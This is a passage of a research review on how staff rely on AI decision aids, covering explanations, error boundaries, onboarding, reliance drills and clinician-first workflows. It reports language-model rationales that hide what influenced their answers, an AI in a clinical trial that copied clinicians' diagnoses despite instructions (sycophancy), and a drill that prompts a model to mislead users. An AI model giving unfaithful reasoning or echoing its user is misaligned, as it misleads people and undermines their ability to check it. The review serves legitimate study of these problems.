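Later medical studies have not provided much stronger evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so it did not test whether explanations help people catch errors.

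### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong outputs because checking takes too much effort. Checking many explanations takes nearly as long as doing the task. If an explanation made checking take much less effort than doing the task, people should check more and over-rely less.

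When an AI is rarely wrong, checking its output saves time only if the check is quick. Suppose an undetected error causes an hour of extra work, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit is about 29 seconds. These figures ignore correct outputs that staff overturn by mistake, which would lower the limits.

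The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It also made participants more accurate there, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

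A written version of the same path ("left, left, up, right") did not help. It contained the same information, but participants had to trace it through the maze themselves. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate of over-reliance could well be above zero. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze, which suggests that people check more when the result matters more.

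The mazes suited the theory unusually well because every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone could recognise. An AI at work, however, may give a sensible reason for a wrong answer.

### When the answer can be verified

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a team do better than either the person or the AI alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. Knowing how the AI reached its answer is usually not enough to verify it.

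Two explanations can look alike even though only one makes the AI's answer easy to check. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. In the second, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible. To discover the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

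An AI can give a bad explanation for a right answer, and a person who rejects the answer for that reason introduces an error. If the answer is wrong, the person still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With an AI that is right 10% of the time, their scores rise to 82% and 55%, because they still have to solve the other 90% of cases themselves.

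Fok and Weld also classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the 5 where it did, the team always beat both the person and the AI working alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team failed to beat both. The teams in the remaining 3 succeeded, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

One of those three used similar past images as explanations, so it does not show that past cases add anything. Another image study, which combined highlighted areas with typical examples, found no synergy.

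This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification. The five successful studies also used tasks such as trivia questions and mazes, where an answer is easy to check once it is found. By contrast, no explanation can let staff verify a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome has not happened yet.

*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy biographies but not for hard ones, and it tended to increase over-reliance for the hardest. This at first seems to contradict the maze studies, in which explanations helped only when the task was hard.

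The two results are consistent if the effort of checking depends on what the person already knows. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, even in a maze they could not solve. Highlighted words in a biography are useful mainly to someone who already has an idea of the profession. This interpretation supports Fok and Weld's argument more than a simple rule that explanations help with difficult work. But the experiments also differed in how they measured difficulty, and no study has compared both kinds of explanation on the same task.

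### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models can write a rationale for almost any answer, and some produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text often doesn't show how the model reached its answer, though a reader might assume it does.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews evidence on whether AI models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models that had relied on a hint in the question mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Earlier work found that models influenced by a misleading feature of a question often gave other reasons for their answer. Reasoning models are generally better than other models at disclosing such influences, but their explanations still leave out some that matter.

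*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested whether a small language model used a chain of reasoning that researchers supplied with each question. On common-sense questions, the model was right 82% of the time with an intact chain, which ended with the answer, and 83% of the time when the researchers corrupted the supporting step just before the answer. When the chain stated a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 10%, and the model gave that wrong answer 76% of the time. The model had apparently copied the final answer and made little use of the supporting step.

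This result also complicates some earlier studies, which corrupt a model's reasoning and treat any change in its answer as a sign that the model used the reasoning. The model may only have copied the last line. The experiment used small models and supplied their reasoning, so it doesn't show how often a large model's own rationale is misleading.

Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, a rationale's value depends more on whether a person can use it to verify the answer than on whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. If a model recommends amoxicillin and says "the admission form records no allergies", a doctor can check the form, even if the model chose the drug for another reason. But she cannot safely use the rationale to learn where the model tends to fail (its error boundary). If the model chose amoxicillin because most patients in its data received it, the text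 about allergies would mislead her about that boundary.

People also respond to a rationale's style. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that explanations often make an AI seem more reliable even when the explanations are wrong. It also argues that tests of a model's reasoning usually ignore how users perceive that reasoning. A rationale that reflects the model's reasoning more faithfully could therefore still make staff too willing to accept errors.

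### Citations and sources

A citation can let a person check a claim, provided that the source is relevant and the person opens it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual and reasoning questions. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants submitted the same answer in 9 of 13 cases. They were slightly more confident in these wrong answers than in the right answers they accepted (6.15 compared with 5.97 on a seven-point scale).

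One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and got the question right.

Across the whole study, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. The study was small, and participants chose whether to check, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

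The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which they controlled what people saw. Each participant answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a simulated language model that was wrong half the time. Written explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in the older experiments. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources.

This gives some support to both accounts. Most participants probably did not know the answers, so they had little way to test a fluent explanation, but they could check an answer against a source when they were given one. However, the questions were factual with short answers, and participants were not under the time pressure of having patients waiting.

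The puzzle game and the review of default court judgments support the same conclusion, since people in both could compare the AI's output with an original request or document. Neither study shows how well links or highlighted evidence would work for a doctor, whose sources may be incomplete or contradict each other.

### Explained alerts in intensive care

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's early warning score will trigger an alert, and lists three factors behind each prediction.

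The researchers showed the clinicians two patients, each with explanations from two methods. Every prediction was right, but the explanations varied in quality. For one patient, the main factor listed by one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alert, but none of the factors listed by the other method did. Such differences mostly didn't bother the clinicians as long as the prediction was right. One nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was "not that great".

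This is a sensible response to a correct alert, since ignoring the alert because of a poor explanation could harm the patient. But on a real ward, clinicians don't know whether an alert is correct when it appears. If they are used to seeing odd explanations beside correct alerts, an odd explanation beside a false alert may not make them suspicious. The study did not test this because it included no false alerts.

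Twelve of the 14 clinicians said that explanations should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the alert against everything else they knew. Ten wanted useful information such as trends in vital signs instead of routine facts such as length of stay. A nurse can check a rising breathing rate at the bedside. She can also confirm a nine-day hospital stay, but that tells her little about whether the patient is deteriorating now.

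### What to show when time is short

The research supports a fairly narrow design rule. A system should show staff evidence that would look different if the output were wrong, in a form they can check much faster than they could do the task themselves. For the amoxicillin recommendation, this means linking to the allergy record. For a deterioration alert, it could mean showing the latest breathing rate, its trend and the time of the reading. Where no such evidence exists, an explanation may help developers find faults in the model, but an employer should not count on it to help staff catch errors.

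Even quick checks add up. On the hypothetical ward, a nurse who spent 30 seconds on each explanation would need 70 minutes for the 140 alarms. If the system also explained the 860 cases in which it raised no alarm, checking those would take her more than seven additional hours.

The maze and biography experiments did not vary the time limit, so they cannot show how quickly checking fails under time pressure. Zhang provides some indirect evidence. In an image task, 34 people relied on the AI less appropriately when brain recordings indicated a higher mental workload, and explanations made no significant difference. In another experiment, over-reliance grew as 47 people worked through 50 decisions, even when they did only five at a time with breaks of at least an hour.

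Pilots whom Zhang interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected questioning every recommendation, because it would add to their work when they were already busy. An employer can reduce this burden by choosing a few checks that staff must always make. For example, a hospital could require doctors to open the allergy record before every antibiotic prescription and leave the other links optional. The check would take only a few seconds each time, but it would catch only the type of error the hospital had anticipated.

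## How do staff learn where a system fails?

A hospital that wants doctors to make a few quick checks has to know which errors they should check for. Staff likewise need to know the system's error boundary (which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong) to decide which outputs to double-check.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that takes a case and the system's output and returns "right" or "wrong". A person's mental model is her own version of this function. It may differ from the real one because she has seen too few cases, or because she and the system have different information. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, while the system has test results that she hasn't read.

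The error boundary differs from the *decision boundary*, which separates one output from another. For the ward alarm, the decision boundary is the threshold at which it sounds. A nurse can know that threshold exactly and still not know which patients the alarm gets wrong.

### Simple, complex and random errors

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how people learn an AI's error boundary. Participants inspected objects on a simulated assembly line, advised by an AI called Marvin. Each time, they could accept Marvin's verdict on whether the object was defective or press a button that computed the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting a verdict was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

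The researchers chose at random which kinds of object were defective, so participants could not become better inspectors. They could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

Marvin failed on one kind of object in the simpler version, such as red squares, and on two kinds in the more complex version, such as red squares and small circles. Participants earned more when the pattern was simpler. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

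Even a simple pattern took time to learn. One participant played with a version of the AI system, Marvin, that failed on small circles. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before she learned to override those too. After another mistake on a red one, she worked out that colour made no difference. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds.

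The researchers also varied how consistent the errors were. When Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem group, but never outside it, participants still improved over time, though the pattern was harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the problem group and 15% of all other objects, participants hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action even late in the game.

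Scattered errors also make a system less valuable to someone who understands it perfectly. Accepting Marvin's verdict on a case outside the problem group earned an average of 1 cent when Marvin was wrong on 15% of such cases (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong on them.

The game had 25 participants in each condition. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, but this may also have removed some slow learners. Participants learned the result of every decision immediately, and the button always gave them the right answer. Staff rarely have either advantage, and the physicians in Vinas's experiments failed to spot a false pattern even when they saw outcomes immediately. There has also been little follow-up, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error.

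### Can a less accurate system make a better team?

Bansal and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate AI can make the team more accurate if its errors are easier to predict. They did not test this directly, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen.

Suppose system A is right in 94 of 100 cases, and nothing distinguishes its six errors from the other cases. Staff have no reason to doubt any particular output, so they accept them all and the team gets 94 right. System B is right in 92 cases, but all eight errors are among the ten cases with missing blood results. Staff decide those ten cases themselves and accept the other 90 outputs, which are all right. If they get nine of the ten right, the team gets 99 right.

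Even if staff remembered the rule for only half of the ten patients, the team would still get between 95 and 96 cases right on average. But if staff got fewer than four of the ten right, the hospital would have been better off with system A. This is a real possibility, because missing blood results make diagnosis harder for doctors too.

An employer that compares only accuracy would choose system A. To choose better, it would need a list of each system's errors and would need to test whether its own staff could recognise and correct them.

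### When an update moves the boundary

A new version of a system can be more accurate and still make errors that staff don't expect. Suppose an old model is right in 90 of 100 cases. Staff have learned which ten it gets wrong, and they decide those themselves and get nine right, so the team gets 99 right.

The new model is right in 94 of 100 cases. It succeeds in nine of the ten cases that the old model got wrong, but fails in five that the old model got right. *Compatibility* is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right, here 85 out of 90, or 94%.

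If nobody tells staff about the change, they will keep accepting the 90 outputs they have learned to trust, although only 85 are now right. They will also keep deciding the other ten cases themselves and get nine right. The team's score will fall from 99 to 94, the same score the new model would have got alone.

| | Old model | New model, 94% compatible | New model, 100% compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
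| Right outputs per 100 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| Team score if staff keep their old habits | 99 | 94 | 99 |
| Team score once staff learn the new boundary | 99 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

A fully compatible update with the same accuracy, shown in the last column, would do no harm while staff adjusted. Once staff have learned the new boundary, either update raises the team's score by only 0.4 cases per 100 over the old model, because staff were already catching most of the old model's errors. With the less compatible update, the team loses five cases per 100 until staff have learned the new boundary.

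*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a 2019 companion paper by the same group, found that this can happen with real people. As Bansal and colleagues summarise it, an update to a more accurate but incompatible model can make the team perform worse, because it breaks the mental models people have built up. As a remedy, the paper proposed that developers add a penalty during training for each case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A heavier penalty protects what staff have learned, but may leave the new model less accurate than it could have been.

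Later work applied the same reasoning to models in general. Part of this work showed formally, for a simple setting, that a model trained to suit its user's mental model can produce a better team than the most accurate model does.

A hospital that buys its system usually cannot change how the developer trains it. But if the hospital keeps past cases with known outcomes, it can test the old and new versions on them before switching. It can then tell staff what the new failures have in common, or warn them that there is no obvious pattern. The hospital can't prepare staff for drift this way, because drift changes where the system fails without a scheduled update.

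### What to tell staff before they start

An accuracy figure is the simplest information to give new users. It helps them decide how much to rely on the system overall, but not which outputs to doubt. It may also lead them to doubt themselves, as Schlicker and colleagues suspected happened in the heart-sound experiment.

Medical staff may need more than this. Accurate predictions alone are not enough for people to work well with a diagnostic assistant, so *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) examined what information medical experts want when they are first introduced to one. The researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer.

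This work influenced the "human-AI card" that new users receive in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The card describes the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data and what it was trained to do. It also compares the AI's average performance with people's and lists groups of cases where the AI does unusually well or badly. Mozannar and colleagues consider this the minimum a person should know before working with an AI.

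Writing introductory material can also change developers' understanding of what users need, as *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues) describes in the case of a guide to a prostate cancer system. Health workers without a technical background may need a different kind of introduction. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students for *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI* because researchers still knew little about how to introduce AI to such users.

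A list of known weak spots is more useful than an average if staff can recognise the cases it describes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers share their test findings as short descriptions of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the study used simulated AI systems and descriptions, so it did not have to find the weak spots of a real system.

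The card that Mozannar and colleagues used in one experiment shows how a list can fail to help. Participants had to say whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for images with one to four, and 86% for images with none. These figures differ widely, but participants could not tell which one applied without already knowing whether the image contained a traffic light. For the groups they could recognise, such as images without cars or images taken in daytime, accuracy was between 75% and 83%, close to the overall accuracy of 78%.

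### Practice and learned descriptions

Staff can also learn a system's weak spots through practice, as long as somebody tells them which outputs were right. Everyday work teaches them slowly when a weak spot is rare. If a radiologist reads 50 X-rays a day and the system performs poorly on a type that makes up 2% of them, she will see about one a day. A hospital with 10,000 past X-rays has about 200 of that type and can put several into one training session.

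Practice does not ensure that people draw the right lesson. In an earlier study by Mozannar's group, participants saw examples of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses and described the pattern in their own words. Only half described it accurately, and those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore developed a method, IntegrAI, that automatically finds and describes the patterns. It needs cases with known answers, as well as records of what people decided without the AI and when they chose to rely on it.

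The software represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together. It then searches for regions where people would do better by relying on the AI where they now ignore it, or by ignoring it where they now rely on it. The gain from a region is how many more cases people would get right if they made that change. The software keeps a region if the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too large, and the same advice suits most of its cases.

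A language model then describes the region in words, starting with 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside. The software looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description to correct these errors. For one set of road images, the first description mentioned highways at night but omitted that the roads were empty. After the software found a similar image of a busy street, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

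Each region becomes a short lesson. The participant judges one example with the AI's help and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description of the region, sees more examples from it, and learns how accurate people and the AI are there. At the end, she repeats any lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tested this on the traffic-light task, with about 50 online participants in each condition and 20 test images per person. All participants saw the card, including those who had no lessons.

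| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| With AI, after practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% |
| With AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |
| With AI and on-screen advice about when to rely on it, no lessons | 81.4% |
| With AI, after full lessons and with on-screen advice | 79.9% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points, and the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. Participants who had the full lessons also answered faster than those who had none (5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8).

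It is less clear whether the descriptions were responsible. Practice without them raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which was not significant, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the gains from the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, little more than the standard error of that difference. The lessons also used practice examples chosen by different methods. A larger trial would be needed to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of practice.

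The same approach did not help people answer multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. They scored 52.8% alone, 75.0% with the AI, and 74.4% with the AI after lessons, while the AI alone scored 72.9%. The researchers suggest that the AI was so much better than the participants that there was little room for improvement. People could also already see when to be careful, because the model's explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer the question. Participants who got on-screen advice without lessons scored 69.8%, though this drop was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

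These were short studies with members of the public, who took the test straight after the lessons. They do not show whether a nurse would remember the lessons a month later or apply them during a busy shift.

Reviews of workplace training can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan, 2026) concludes that AI education reduces nurses' mental workload and makes their decisions faster and more accurate. Only 3 of the 34 publications it reviewed were original empirical studies, while 30 were themselves reviews or overviews and one was a study protocol. One of the three original studies used AI in virtual reality to practise communication between professions, not to teach nurses when an AI's output is likely to be wrong. The claimed benefits are plausible, but this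 review provides little evidence for them.

### Reliance drills

Employers cannot tell from training whether staff will catch errors in their daily work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing this by secretly putting mistakes into an AI's output. Staff pass a *reliance drill* if they notice and reject the mistake. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that many companies send to their employees.

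An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, GPT-4o mini usually answered a question about an abnormal heart sound correctly. When they told it to mislead, it named the wrong heart condition and gave a convincing explanation.

The main example is a system that drafts doctors' replies to patients. About one draft in every thousand would contain a small but medically important mistake. If a doctor tried to send such a draft, the system would block the email and flag her as possibly over-reliant.

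Hunter and colleagues propose several safeguards. Before a drill, the organisation assesses what could go wrong and whether it can stop the drill in time. Doctors could suspend drills when a message is urgent. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, drills should take place only in a separate training environment. After a drill, investigators check for any harm, explain the exercise to staff and watch for effects on morale. Staff who fail a drill first get a warning, then a training course only if the problem continues.

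Drills could also make staff too suspicious, so that they reject good advice, or lead them to switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. An employer should therefore track how often staff change correct drafts, because a general rise in suspicion would improve drill results while making the team less accurate.

There is no evidence yet that drills work. Hunter and colleagues ran no drills, but they outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they improve or worsen overall performance.

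At the suggested frequency, drills would also be too rare to measure any one doctor's detection rate well. A doctor who sends 10,000 AI-drafted emails a year would face about ten drills. If she catches 80% of mistakes, she would have about an 11% chance of catching all ten, so a perfect record would not prove that she is especially careful. But 100 such doctors would face about 1,000 drills, enough to estimate their average detection rate to within two or three percentage points.

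Drills are more likely to teach staff where a system fails if the planted mistakes resemble its known failures and the debriefing explains what those mistakes have in common. If an investigator plants errors that the system would never make, staff may learn to look in the wrong places.

### Do general-purpose models have a boundary that staff can learn?

The systems in most of these experiments did one narrow task. A general-purpose language model may draft a letter, summarise a patient's history and calculate a dose, and it may be good at one of these tasks but bad at another. Researchers call this uneven pattern a *jagged frontier*, because such models can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

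In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing they would receive 50 cents for each success.

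Participants bid less after seeing more errors, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had seen only ten attempts and had to write the new requests themselves.

The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off the tool more than failures on hard ones, but the difference in average bids was small and not statistically significant (23 cents compared with 25). People did not seem to mind an unusual pattern of errors. However, the comparison averaged bids across simple and complex diagrams, so it does not show whether participants learned to avoid the tool where it was weak.

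To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues suggest separating how well a tool's abilities match a person's expectations from how easily the person can see those abilities. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and this confuses nobody. In the experiment, both patterns of error depended on the diagram's complexity and were probably easy to see. The researchers propose testing less visible patterns next, such as errors caused by unusual characters in a label, and expect these to reduce reliance more.

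Many language model errors are of this less visible kind. Rephrasing a question can change whether a model answers it correctly, and even the same wording can produce different answers, as Kalai and colleagues found when they asked for a birthday three times. In Bansal's terms, the boundary between right and wrong answers is then partly random, and people learned least under that condition. Anthis and colleagues also cite research showing that people who see a model perform one task often cannot predict how well it will do another. Each new version of a model may also change where it fails.

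Staff therefore probably cannot learn one error boundary for everything a general-purpose model does, but a boundary for a single job is more realistic. Mozannar and colleagues found school and university subjects in which GPT-3.5 was significantly better or worse than its average, so its errors were not entirely random. Lessons about these patterns did not help, however. An employer could fix the task, the instructions and the model version, collect a few hundred outputs with known right answers, and look for groups of cases where errors cluster. If there are none that staff can recognise, training them to spot the weak cases will not work, and the employer will need another way to decide which outputs they should check.

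## Who should see a case first, and which cases should go to a person?

When staff cannot learn which outputs to doubt, an employer can still change the order of the work. Either the AI answers first and a person accepts or overrides its answer, or the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's. The employer can also have the AI decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person by rule, which researchers call *deferral*.

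These arrangements take different amounts of staff time. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, a full reading takes five minutes and checking an AI's answer takes two. Checking every answer takes doctors about 33 hours. If they read every X-ray first and then spend a minute comparing their answer with the AI's, they need 100 hours. If the AI decides 800 cases and doctors read the other 200, they need about 17 hours, but nobody checks the 800.

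### Making people think first

A person who sees the AI's answer right away may never form her own view. Cognitive forcing is a step in the work that makes her think for herself. In medicine, it can be a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

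The study compared two ordinary designs with three forcing designs. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The first forcing design made participants answer before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer, the second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

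| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design answered correctly about three times as often as those with an ordinary design. But people who worked on the same meals without AI did much better than either group.

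The forcing designs also brought no overall gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing may therefore have made people reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones, but both figures are rough and the gap could be chance.

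The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting 30 seconds. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering first did not protect people from a failing AI either.

Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who let staff choose the most pleasant design might get the one with which they catch the fewest errors. Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. That difference appeared when participants had to find both the ingredient and its best replacement, but the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

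### AI first or clinician first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whether it came from a clinician or the AI.

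The AI was GPT-4 with a detailed set of instructions. It analysed the case, showed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians could then discuss the case with it.

The 27 clinicians in the AI-first group could use the system from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

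| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The 75% comes from the initial answers of the clinician-first group. The paper gives the AI-alone score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The abstract's figure may come from the median of 89.5% given in the discussion. The AI-alone score is based on only 30 responses and did not differ significantly from the scores of clinicians who used the AI.

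Clinicians scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI or the clinician saw the case first. The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, because the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. The AI-first group did score a statistically significant 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions.

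That result does not mean that seeing the AI's answer first helps people catch errors. The AI outscored unaided clinicians, so an arrangement that led them to follow it more would tend to raise their average score. Having clinicians answer first should help most when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not report those cases separately.

In the clinician-first group, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after the clinician consulted the AI. They fell in 12 cases (8%), usually by one point out of four. The AI-first clinicians did not record an answer before consulting the AI, so it is unknown how often the AI made their decisions worse.

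Clinicians in the AI-first group spent an average of 631 seconds on a case, compared with 688 in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gains, because an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found almost none when physicians used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. Their explanation is plausible, but the new trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4. Its participants were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

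Written cases, or *vignettes*, leave out much of a doctor's job. The vignettes in this trial supplied the patient's history, examination findings and test results, which a doctor normally has to obtain by asking the right questions and ordering the right tests. The format may also favour the AI, since language models are trained on many similar texts. Everett and colleagues describe their trial as exploratory, and six cases are too few to show how well the system would work for unusual patients.

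### When the AI copies the clinician

The clinician-first order is meant to produce two independent opinions. In this trial it often did not, because the AI received the clinician's answers in the same message as the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so.

Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. In the clinician-first group, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%). When the AI had not seen any clinician's answers, its analysis contained all three diagnoses from a clinician who had worked on the same case in only one instance (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The gap for diagnoses is large, but the researchers added this check after the trial, it covered only two of the six vignettes, and another language model judged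 which answers matched.

The AI had anchored on the person. Everett and colleagues connect this with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI is much less informative when one copies the other. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right about 96% of the time. If the AI repeats her answer instead, they always agree and are right only 75% of the time. She may feel reassured in both situations and has no way to tell them apart.

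A hospital could avoid the problem by having the software send the model only the case, save the model's answer, and then bring in the doctor's answer. This approach would not depend on the model following an instruction to ignore something it has already read, but the trial did not test it.

### How radiologists combine two opinions

Even when an AI's opinion is independent, a doctor has to decide how far it should change her mind. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient, which the AI lacked, did. They report the same findings in the August 2026 version of the paper.

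They trace the lack of improvement to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which economists call *automation neglect*. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, although both were often based on the same signs in the same image.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 50% after reading an X-ray. The AI then gives an output that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the output reflects signs she has not noticed, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the chance should be 80%. If the AI has only reacted to a shadow she already took into account, the output adds no information and she should stay at 50%.

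Suppose she always treats the output as new evidence but gives it half its proper weight, doubling the odds instead of quadrupling them. She ends up at 67% both times. She has raised her estimate too little when the AI's output added information and too much when it didn't. Telling her to trust the AI more would fix the first case but make the second worse.

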